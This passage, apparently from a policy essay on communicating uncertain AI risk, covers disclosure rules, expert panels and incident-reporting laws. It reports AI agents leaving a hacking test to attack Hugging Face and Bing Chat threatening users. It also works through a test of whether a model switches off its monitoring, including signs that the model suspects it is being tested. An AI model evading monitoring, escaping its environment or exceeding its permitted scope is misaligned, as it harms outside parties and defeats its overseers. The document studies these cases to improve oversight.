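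The usual argument for giving a number is that leaving it out doesn't remove the guess. A researcher who writes "a serious risk" has a rough probability in mind, and readers will supply their own. The experiments on IPCC terms suggest that readers' probabilities will differ widely. Numbers can also be scored. When forecasters gave figures for AI companies' revenue or test results, anyone could see how far off they were, whereas nobody could mark "AI will advance rapidly" as wrong.

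Scoring helps with predictions that could come true sooner than extinction, such as Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, but it can't settle forecasts of extinction. Someone who gets several of the nearer-term predictions badly wrong gives others a reason to discount their extinction forecast.

A bare figure can look like a measurement, but that doesn't justify banning numbers. A researcher could write, "My guess is between 1% and 20% by 2050, based more on arguments than data." That wording makes it clear that the figure is a guess. An official panel has less reason to give a number of its own. It could report the spread of experts' estimates and grade the evidence behind them, which would fit the IPCC's rules.

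### Wordings that block particular misuses

Hardly any experiments have included an opponent who quotes a researcher's caveats, so the evidence for the following practices comes mostly from past cases in which people misused statements.

An uncertain risk is harder to misuse when a summary says what is known before what is not. A lobbyist who finds a caveat at the start can present it as the conclusion, and people often repeat only the beginning, as British ministers did with the report on BSE. The UN panel's passage on biological weapons begins with the finding that AI is lowering the expertise needed. If it had begun with "the extent of this risk remains poorly understood", the facts would be the same, but a hostile reader could quote only the caveat.

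Giving a range and its source makes it harder to pass off one person's opinion as a measurement, or to quote only the end of the range that suits an argument. The sentence should also state the event, the date and any conditions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2030 depend on how capable AI has become by then, so quoting one without its condition would mislead people. The IPCC guidance similarly advises authors to judge a cause separately from what would follow from it.

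Readers may not notice how wide a range is, as van der Bles's experiment suggested. Budescu and colleagues found that people gave narrower estimates when they saw narrower ranges, but those ranges were printed beside the probability terms, so some readers may simply have copied them. It is safer to say outright that a range is wide and why, as in "this range is wide because experts disagree."

A statement about an uncertain risk is harder to misuse if it separates "no evidence of harm" from "evidence of no harm". Someone who has not looked for harm can truthfully report no evidence of it. Evidence of no harm requires a search that would probably have found the harm if it existed. Mixing up the two lets a company present a lack of research as evidence of safety.

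It is just as easy to mistake the lack of a safety guarantee for evidence of danger. The UN panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. That alone would be weak evidence of danger, because there is no scientific guarantee that a bridge will stand either. The panel's argument depends on its next statement, that agents have already violated instructions.

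**State what a test could have detected.** "The model passed" invites people to assume that the test would have caught any problem. A simple calculation shows how much a clean result rules out. If a model fails in a share p of runs, the chance that it passes all n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for a large number of runs:

highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result ≈ 3 / n

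A model that passes 100 test runs without a failure could still fail about 3% of the time. This estimate assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues report that companies added safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. This wording avoids both claiming that the models would help and treating an inconclusive test as a pass.

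Stating which way past forecasts were wrong makes it harder for a sceptic to argue that AI forecasts have been unreliable and so there is no reason to worry. Errors that mostly go in one direction are informative. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored AI forecasts covering 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

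Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most, but he still badly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. He predicted that the best score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, and it was 94% by September.

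These were forecasts of what AI could do and earn, so they don't show that people underestimate its dangers. Some warnings, including those about releasing GPT-2, overstated the danger. A campaigner who cited Todd to argue that the risk must be higher than experts think would be stretching his result. The accurate wording is narrower: "Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and nobody can yet check their forecasts of catastrophe." The UN panel did this briefly when it called older results on AI's research skills "a floor, not a ceiling", because the systems had improved since.

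An uncertain risk is harder to misuse when the researcher says which decisions the uncertainty does not affect. This answers the argument that governments should wait until experts agree. In the earlier worked example, a reporting rule was worth having across the whole range of estimates, so a researcher could write, "We don't know where in this range the risk lies, but the case for incident reporting holds throughout it." The researcher should also name the decisions that do depend on the answer, such as a pause if the accident would cost $1 trillion. Leaving those out would turn the statement into campaigning, and an opponent would be right to complain.

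**Researchers can say what would change their estimate.** They might write, "We would lower our estimate if outside teams could reliably catch models that hide their abilities, and raise it if agents escaped another secure test." They can then ask their critics to name the results that would change their minds. Tobacco companies never had to do this, so they could keep calling for more research. Naming the results also protects researchers when they revise a forecast, because they can point to the reason they gave in advance. The UN panel's list of evidence gaps would be more useful if it named findings that would close them.

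### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a team gives an AI model 300 chances to switch off the software that monitors it, and the model never does. The team's first draft is "We found no evidence that the model is dangerous."

The main problem is the word "dangerous", which covers far more than the team tested. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event as precisely as possible before describing how likely it is, because readers may otherwise disagree about what the event is as well as its probability. The second draft is therefore "The model never switched off its monitoring software in 300 test runs."

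Next, the team adds what the test could have detected: "We would probably have caught a model that does this once in 100 runs, and probably missed one that does it once in 1,000." The test had a 95% chance of catching the first model and a 74% chance of missing the second.

The team then looks at how realistic the test was and adds, "In 60 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently in ordinary use." If the team counts only the other 240 runs, the highest failure rate compatible with the result rises from about 1% to 1.25%. Even that may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

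Finally, the team explains what it will do: "We are keeping the monitoring in place, and would stop using the model if it tried to switch the monitoring off in ordinary use." This commits the team to a decision that doesn't depend on the exact failure rate, and states what finding would change that decision.

A hostile reader could still find something to quote in every version.

| What the team adds | Quotation for someone who wants to reassure | Quotation for someone who wants to alarm |
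|---|---|---|
| First draft | "no evidence that the model is dangerous" | None, though a critic could call the team complacent |
| The behaviour tested | "never switched off its monitoring software" | "300 test runs", with "only" in front |
| What the test could detect | "would probably have caught" | "probably missed" |
| How realistic the test was | "may behave differently in ordinary use", as a reason to dismiss such tests | "the model wrote that it might be in a test" |
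| What the team will do | "keeping the monitoring in place", as a reason not to regulate | "would stop using the model" |

The longer final version gives opponents more phrases to choose from. But a lobbyist can quote the whole first draft and still mislead people, because it is itself misleading. To misuse the final version, the lobbyist has to cut something out or add a false inference, which anyone who finds the original can see. A reporter could expose this in ten minutes, though many won't check.

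Few news stories have room for all four sentences, so the team should write a shorter version before someone else does. "The model passed a test that was too small to catch rare failures" fits in a headline and includes the test's limit. A lobbyist could still stop after "passed a test", but would have to cut the sentence in half.

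## Which openness rules help researchers, and which are used against them?

A reporter can catch a lobbyist quoting half a sentence only if the original is public. Rules on declaring interests, sharing data and publishing study plans similarly let people check the money and methods behind a claim. A good rule makes manufactured doubt easier to spot and gives interested parties little to use against honest researchers. Many rules do one of these well and the other badly.

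### Declaring interests

In 2024, Bommasani's group published an article calling for a high standard of evidence before governments commit themselves. It listed only the authors' academic posts, but Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 also had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was a vice president at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded technology companies. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but it named none of them, so readers still could not tell which authors had ties to industry.

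Casper and colleagues were right that a policymaker might have read the article differently had it disclosed the ties. They also called the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive. The omission may have been careless, since Pineau's job was well known in the field, though a legislator's assistant probably would not have known about it.

The group's 2025 article in *Science* is much more open. It discloses company ties for eight of its 20 authors, including a part-time job at Meta, a consultancy with NVIDIA and a seat on the board of Inflection AI, though it lists none for Varoquaux. It also calls for governments to make major AI companies disclose more about safety, so a reader who guessed its slant from those ties would probably have been wrong.

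Safety groups should pass the same test. Many depend on a few donors, and one of the largest has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Readers of a group's warning should know if it has that funding, just as they should know that Liang co-founded an AI company.

An honest organisation can be criticised for declaring an interest. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed on its website that its executive director shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. Critics have often quoted the passage as evidence of a cosy network, but their case would have been much stronger if a journalist had uncovered the relationships.

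Strong opinions are harder to classify than financial interests. The climate panel's conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC 2024) distinguishes a conflict, in which someone could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions, from a bias, which is a strongly held view. The panel tries to resolve conflicts or exclude people who have them, but it handles bias by choosing authors who disagree with one another. By that standard, someone convinced that AI will kill everyone has a bias, and so does someone who finds the idea absurd. A researcher whose salary comes from donors worried about extinction is closer to having a conflict, though usually a smaller one than a company founder who owns shares has.

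### Does disclosure change what readers think?

Disclosing who funded a study can lead readers to discount sound research. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named industry funding as when it named the National Institutes of Health. The doctors discounted industry trials whether they were well run or badly run. A company could exploit this habit to discredit a sound study by pointing to its funder.

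Other readers barely react to disclosed interests. In a trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Leslie John and colleagues showed authors' declarations of interest to some peer reviewers but not to others. The two groups gave almost identical scores across 1,480 manuscripts. Participants in Van Antwerpen's experiment with news items also mostly ignored the critic's stake.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high, and those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off than those who were not told about the advisers' pay.

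None of these experiments involved AI, but they suggest that a declaration is more useful to an investigator than to an ordinary reader, because it shows where to look for a slant. They also support naming the company and the size of the stake, since a vague note like the one from October 2024 gives an investigator nothing to follow up.

### Who has to open their files?

According to the public health blog The Pump Handle (2007), Philip Morris asked for the data behind Elizabeth Fontham's study of second-hand smoke and lung cancer, then went to court, and turned to legislation when both attempts failed. A tobacco industry document described a "best case" scenario in which a federal law required researchers to share data and efforts to ban smoking then stalled. *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes how Philip Morris formed coalitions with other companies,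 sponsored symposia on "research integrity" and drafted wording for new laws.

Congress passed two such laws. The Data Access Act of 1998 was the first to require that all raw data from federally funded studies be publicly available, according to UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005). The Data Quality Act, passed two years later, let outsiders file complaints about information that federal agencies published. Jim Tozzi, who wrote the act, ran the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Learning to Love the Data Quality Act* quotes him as saying later, "There's no doubt that we were funded by industry".

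Most scientists would support the stated aims of both laws. Neff and Goldman (2005) accept that some "sound science" rules can improve decisions, although interested parties have also demanded more review purely to cause delay. The 1998 law was lopsided because it covered taxpayer-funded research but not company-funded research. A cigarette maker could use it to demand an academic's raw data while keeping its own rat studies private.

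The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed what became known as the "secret science" rule on 30 April 2018 and published the final version on 6 January 2021, two weeks before President Trump's first term ended, according to the EPA. The rule would have required the agency to give less weight to studies whose underlying data were not publicly available, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program explains.

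Supporters of the rule reasonably argued that people who pay for a regulation should be able to check the evidence behind it. However, health researchers often promise to keep participants' medical records private, and under the rule a study could lose influence because its researchers had kept that promise. Critics' main example was the Harvard Six Cities study of 1993, which followed more than 8,000 adults and linked fine particles in the air to earlier death.

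The Harvard researchers had already shown another way to let critics check their work. In the late 1990s they gave their data to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly. Its analysts largely confirmed the findings in 2000, without publishing anyone's medical history.

The secret science rule lasted less than a month. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), Judge Brian Morris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana concluded that the rule was substantive, though the EPA had treated it as internal procedure. The agency, by then under President Biden, asked him to cancel the rule, and he did so on 1 February 2021. He did not need to decide whether regulators should discount studies with private data, so a later administration was free to try again.

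### When a government requires scientists to admit uncertainty

In May 2025 Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists the order's nine principles, which include being "communicative of error and uncertainty", accepting negative results and having no conflicts of interest. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) says agencies will acknowledge scientific uncertainties and be open about how likely their scenarios are. A climate scientist or an AI researcher could agree with all of this.

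The main problem is who judges whether a scientist has complied. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* points out that a senior appointee in each agency enforces the policy, so political appointees oversee the agency's research. Because no study reports all of its uncertainty, an appointee who dislikes a finding could complain that the study had not reported enough.

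The EPA's list of steps taken under the order includes a proposal to let the agency choose which uses and routes of exposure to cover when it reviews a chemical already on the market. The EPA presents this as an advance in reproducibility, transparency and peer review. There may be good reasons for a narrower review, but leaving out a route of exposure doesn't make the review easier to reproduce.

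Critics of the order make stronger accusations. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *The Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression of Science*, write that agencies have cited it to remove scientific information from public view and to cast doubt on established findings. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group that published their article, had already traced the order's methods to a 1997 "Sound Science Plan" funded by Philip Morris in its own *Fool's Gold*. The similarity is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the order has the same purpose as the plan, and the group opposes much of what the administration does.

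A secret science rule would be especially harmful for AI. Researchers who find a way to make a model help with a biological weapon should not publish their prompts, and AI companies keep many other test results private. If officials could rely only on public data, they would have to discount some of the most alarming evidence, while a company could publish every reassuring test in full. Having a trusted outside body check the private data, as the Health Effects Institute did, avoids both problems.

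### Scrutiny or harassment?

In late July 2009, four months before the theft of the University of East Anglia's emails, the university's small climate unit received about 60 requests for information in less than a week. Many came from readers of a sceptical blog, who sent nearly identical letters, each about a different group of countries. The unit could not have answered them all promptly, but it had also handled earlier requests badly. Its director, Phil Jones, had asked colleagues to delete emails about an IPCC report.

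In 2010, an inquiry led by Sir Muir Russell did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, but found that they had repeatedly failed to be properly open. The inquiry team also downloaded temperature records from public sources and produced its own global trend within two days, so critics could have checked the unit's main result without its permission. By resisting the critics, the scientists made the stolen emails look much worse.

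In *Nature* in 2016, Stephan Lewandowsky and the psychologist Dorothy Bishop tried to distinguish fair scrutiny from harassment. They described researchers who had faced repeated information requests, complaints to their universities, online abuse and threats. They listed ten areas in which to look for warning signs, among researchers as well as critics. They said institutions should look at the whole pattern because no single sign was conclusive. They also proposed that anyone who reanalyses someone else's data should publish a plan first, as careful researchers do, because critics can choose convenient results too.

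One of their examples shows how the word "harassment" can protect weak research. They wrote that some opponents of research on chronic fatigue syndrome used the same strategies as tobacco and climate campaigners. At the time, patients were trying to get data from PACE, a British trial of 641 people that had found benefits from talking therapy and gradually increasing exercise. Queen Mary University of London refused to release the data, partly because it feared harassment. In August 2016 a tribunal ordered it to release the data and called its account of activists' behaviour "grossly exaggerated".

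The patients had good reason to ask. After the trial began, its researchers loosened their definition of recovery, so a patient could meet the recovery threshold on one measure with a score poor enough to qualify for the trial. They reported that 22% of people recovered with each of the two treatments. When critics applied the original definition, the rates were 7% and 4%, and neither was significantly better than the rate with ordinary specialist care.

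The PACE dispute and the East Anglia requests differed more clearly in what the critics asked for than in how angry they were. The PACE patients wanted a dataset that would settle a specific question. In the East Anglia case, the blog's readers sent dozens of requests, mostly about confidentiality agreements with other countries. AI researchers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing whatever is safe to release along with the paper, since a critic who already has the data has less reason to request it.

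### Publishing the plan first

Critics could show that PACE had changed its definition of recovery because the team had published the original one. Many researchers now publicly register their methods and thresholds before collecting data, so that anyone can see whether they change them afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, after registration became compulsory. Improvements in ordinary care may explain part of the fall, because they leave less room for a new treatment to help, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

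A public register also shows how many studies exist, which would have made it clear that the propagandist in the earlier example shared only some of them. The register would need to list nearly every study, but it wouldn't need to include their results.

Registration has drawbacks for AI safety research. Some of the most important findings are surprises, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, which nobody registers a plan to discover. Researchers should still report these findings, but label them as unplanned and repeat the test under a registered plan. New models also appear so quickly that a careful team may finish testing one after its maker has replaced it.

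Interested parties can also abuse registration. They can treat a harmless change of plan as evidence of fraud, so researchers should log each change with a date and a reason. A company can register an easy test that it knows its model will pass, then truthfully announce that it met its own standard. Registration shows that the company didn't change the threshold afterwards, but not that the threshold was strict enough.

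### Studies run by people who disagree

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy has funded, ran a study that brought together 22 people from two groups that disagreed about AI risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

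Neither side moved much. Answering one of the best questions they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few more years of evidence will produce agreement. But the study was useful because it showed that most of the disagreement did not come from one side missing some fact. The groups were also much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

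A joint study is difficult to dismiss as one side's propaganda. In 2010 Richard Muller, a physicist who had criticised climate scientists, set up a project, partly funded by a foundation linked to the oil billionaire Charles Koch, to re-examine the global temperature record. The project confirmed the warming and Muller announced that he had changed his mind, but many opponents of climate policy still rejected the result.

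The main danger is that a study with two equal teams makes a field where most researchers agree look evenly divided, which is the impression the Tobacco Institute wanted its headlines to give. A company could also join a study and then argue about its design for years. Before they start, the partners should agree on a deadline and on each side's right to publish alone if the other withdraws.

### Who sits on the panel?

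The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda* (2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 the federal judge William Young ruled that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had skirted the law when he assembled a small group of like-minded scientists to write a report that played down the scientific consensus on climate change. US law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and to meet in public, which let outsiders challenge the group.

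International panels can't rely on an American judge, so their own rules matter more. The table compares the IPCC's rules with those of the UN's AI panel.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the panel's scientific officers select them | The Secretary-General recommends 40 from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
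| Who sees their declared interests? | Panel officers or a review committee, and the public only in exceptional cases | The UN; the July 2026 report published none |
| Who approves the text? | Governments approve the summary line by line | The members |
| How does disagreement appear? | Authors must identify well-supported rival views | A general statement of "broad" agreement |

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after the scandals over climate scientists' emails and its mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers. A task group thought that the rules for salaried international staff would discourage scientists who work unpaid, according to IPCC (2011). Disclosure forms are therefore confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment ends. This protects volunteers from people looking for material to attack them with, but readers have to trust those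 who review the forms.

The IPCC is much more open about its text. It keeps drafts private while the authors work, then publishes them with every reviewer's comment and the authors' replies (IPCC, 2013). Anyone who suspects that an author altered a chapter for political reasons, as Seitz claimed about Ben Santer's in 1996, can check the drafts and comments. The delay is sensible because opponents could otherwise quote a draft before the authors had corrected it.

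Governments heavily influence the IPCC's summaries. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly account of the process, describes struggles over the narrative that begin when governments approve a report's outline and often return at later meetings. The founders of the UN's AI panel tried to avoid this. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel on its administration and governance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. According to the panel's FAQ, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

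Because governments could not agree on detailed principles, they left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. Oweke also points out that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The UN's *Panel Members* lists the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as co-president of LawZero. He founded the nonprofit to develop safer AI, and it has taken money from donors concerned about extinction. Critics could use these facts to call the panel a tool of industry or a doomer project. Members' jobs don't prove either charge, but the panel could answer both more easily if it published its members' declarations.

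The UN Scientific Panel on AI already has information about its members' interests. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires every candidate to declare financial, professional and personal interests and to keep the declaration up to date. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel's July report included no individual declarations. The report acknowledged support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund without giving amounts or conditions. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

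Tucker and colleagues made the kind of disclosures they asked for. They disclosed that one of them, Dignum, had served on the UN body that proposed creating the panel, and their publisher disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money. The first disclosure strengthens their criticism because it shows that Dignum wanted the panel to exist.

Others have used the call for openness to oppose the panel altogether. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to UN (2026). An American diplomat complained about the "nontransparent way" of choosing members, the Inquirer reports, although the UN had advertised the places and received more than 2,600 applications. The United States also called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, so a more open process would probably not have won its vote. Britain, which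 supported the panel, more usefully asked that members publish their rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

### What does "broad" agreement hide?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. In its July report, it wrote that the contents represent a "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. This caveat lets 40 people publish a report within months without having to agree on every sentence, but readers can't tell whether one member or fifteen doubted the warning about catastrophic outcomes.

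Tucker and colleagues say that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. They are right that the panel should have shown them, but they misquote its caveat as "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote only that no member is *expected* to. The misquotation makes it sound as if all 40 members objected to something, and it shows how easily even a sympathetic critic can overstate a vague caveat.

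They also object that the report focuses on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and never explains how the panel ranked its topics. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's attempt at neutrality was political. The panel defined AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", which he says leaves out the people who design them. He blames Bengio's concern with extinction, but his evidence is a comparison of definitions, which can't show who influenced the wording. The complaint about topics is easier to fix, because the panel could publish its reasons for choosing them.

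Other bodies allow members to record dissent. Where the IPCC can't reach consensus on a report, its principles require it to explain the differing views and record them on request, according to a copy in EPA (2016). The procedures for the International AI Safety Report also let its authors note dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested notes of dissent, along with an advisory council that could change a report's wording by a two-thirds vote. The notes would have helped, but the council would have brought back much of the political bargaining that the panel's founders wanted to avoid.

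A dissent passes the first test, because a member who disagrees in public can't later claim that colleagues suppressed the objection. It does less well on the second, since a lobbyist can cite one dissenter as proof that "the UN's experts are divided". Publishing how many members hold each view makes that harder. "Thirty-four of the 40 members agree, and six think the evidence is too thin" is much more informative than "broad agreement", and the six can explain why. Some members may be too afraid of their employer or government to sign a dissent, so the panel could publish the count and the reasons without the names.

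## What must AI companies disclose for outsiders to judge the risk?

Even a scientific panel that publishes every dissent can judge only the evidence it has, and AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI. They know how their models did in safety tests, what went wrong inside the company, how capable their unreleased models are and what their own staff think of the risk. Part of the uncertainty in the expert surveys therefore exists because companies haven't published what they know, not because of the limits of science.

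A company can mislead outsiders without lying. Hiscott cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark and then released a different one. If so, the score was genuine, but it belonged to a model customers couldn't use. To judge such a score, outsiders would need to know how many versions the company tried and how the others did.

### Bing Chat and Hugging Face

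After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, saying that long ones could confuse the model, but it never gave the full account that Casper and colleagues wanted. A full account would have been fairly easy to give, because Bing Chat could do little except talk and no one was harmed. Microsoft could have explained a failure in its testing without defending itself over an injury.

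OpenAI was much more open about the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published the details, and OpenAI staff added more at a security conference, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company, according to the Californian public broadcaster KQED. The models went looking for the answers to the test. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

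OpenAI may have had little choice but to disclose the incident. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so an outsider already knew part of what had happened. If the models had escaped without touching anyone else's computers, the public would have found out only if OpenAI chose to admit it. The delay is also worrying because companies can't disclose incidents they haven't noticed.

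California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. Legislators wanted early evidence, but under these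 definitions developers mostly have to report incidents only after harm has occurred.

SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of disaster. California passed a narrower law instead. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks settling for the narrower one was a mistake. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it "far from clear" that the attack would count under any of the three.

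From January 2027, California's emergency office must send state legislators a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. If the first summary lists no incidents, it will accurately reflect what the office reviewed, but lobbyists could cite it as proof that the year was safe.

Since the attack, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI also says that voluntary commitments are no longer enough and wants Congress to pass clear rules on reporting incidents. The company may have sincerely changed its mind after a frightening summer, or it may want its rivals to have to disclose embarrassing incidents too. The reporting rules would be equally useful to the public either way.

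### Why a company may prefer not to know

An engineer's email about a design flaw can hurt a company in court. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind, badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. The jury learned that Ford's own crash tests had shown the danger to the fuel tank, and awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the result in 1981. A carmaker that had never run the tests would have faced a weaker case, although its cars would have been just as dangerous.

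Casper and colleagues argue that compulsory documentation reverses this incentive. If every developer has to assess its models and keep the records, a company can no longer protect itself by having none. They also want courts to be able to compare developers' records, so that a careless assessment would look bad next to a thorough one. The easiest way for a company to have good records would then be to assess its models carefully. They call this the "7D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds".

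The argument is convincing about whether a record will exist, but less convincing about what it will contain. Lawyers can edit a compulsory assessment as easily as a voluntary one, and a company that has to write down every danger it finds can look for fewer dangers. A documentation rule therefore has to cover how companies look for dangers as well as what they report.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to address both problems. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". They also accept that they must collect relevant information before anything goes wrong, because afterwards it may be lost or overwritten. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that this duty applies throughout a model's life, not only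 after its release. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own models' attack, which is a good argument for such a duty.

### The rules at the end of 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show that they comply in some other way. The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the act on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

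The table compares the code with SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The European deadlines come from the law firm BCLP.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risk |
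| What officials get | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from models in internal use, normally every three months | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; names of major owners | A report on each model before release; incidents within 2 days for the gravest damage to infrastructure and 5 for serious security breaches |
| What companies may hold back from the public | Trade secrets and anything that endangers security or public safety, with a reason | The same | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
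| Who checks | The emergency office and the attorney general | A new office in the financial regulator, which the companies pay for, and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws put their strictest duties on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. California's largest fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Neither law would require a report on a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay under the computing threshold. California's technology department must recommend by January whether to change the definitions.

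Companies write their own safety frameworks, and the state laws then require them to comply with what they wrote. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its framework. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the accusation and says the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public. But the same arrangement rewards vague drafting, because it is hard to show that a company broke an unclear commitment.

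In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as an answer to the evidence dilemma, because companies design their own precautions and governments check their claims. They accept that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. They also disclose that one writer has since moved to the emergency office that receives these incident reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. Readers can take these moves into account when weighing the praise for the law.

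So far the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. An earlier committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, giving auditors time to build up the trade. The final law doesn't require any. The final RAISE Act also omits outside audits, as well as protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Companies must disclose how far third parties took part in their assessments, but they can legally report that none did.

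### Would these rules have exposed an Exxon?

Exxon's scientists projected global warming accurately while the company stressed the uncertainty in public. An AI company's chief executive could similarly tell reporters that the danger was speculative when the company's own scientists had concluded that its next model would probably escape human control.

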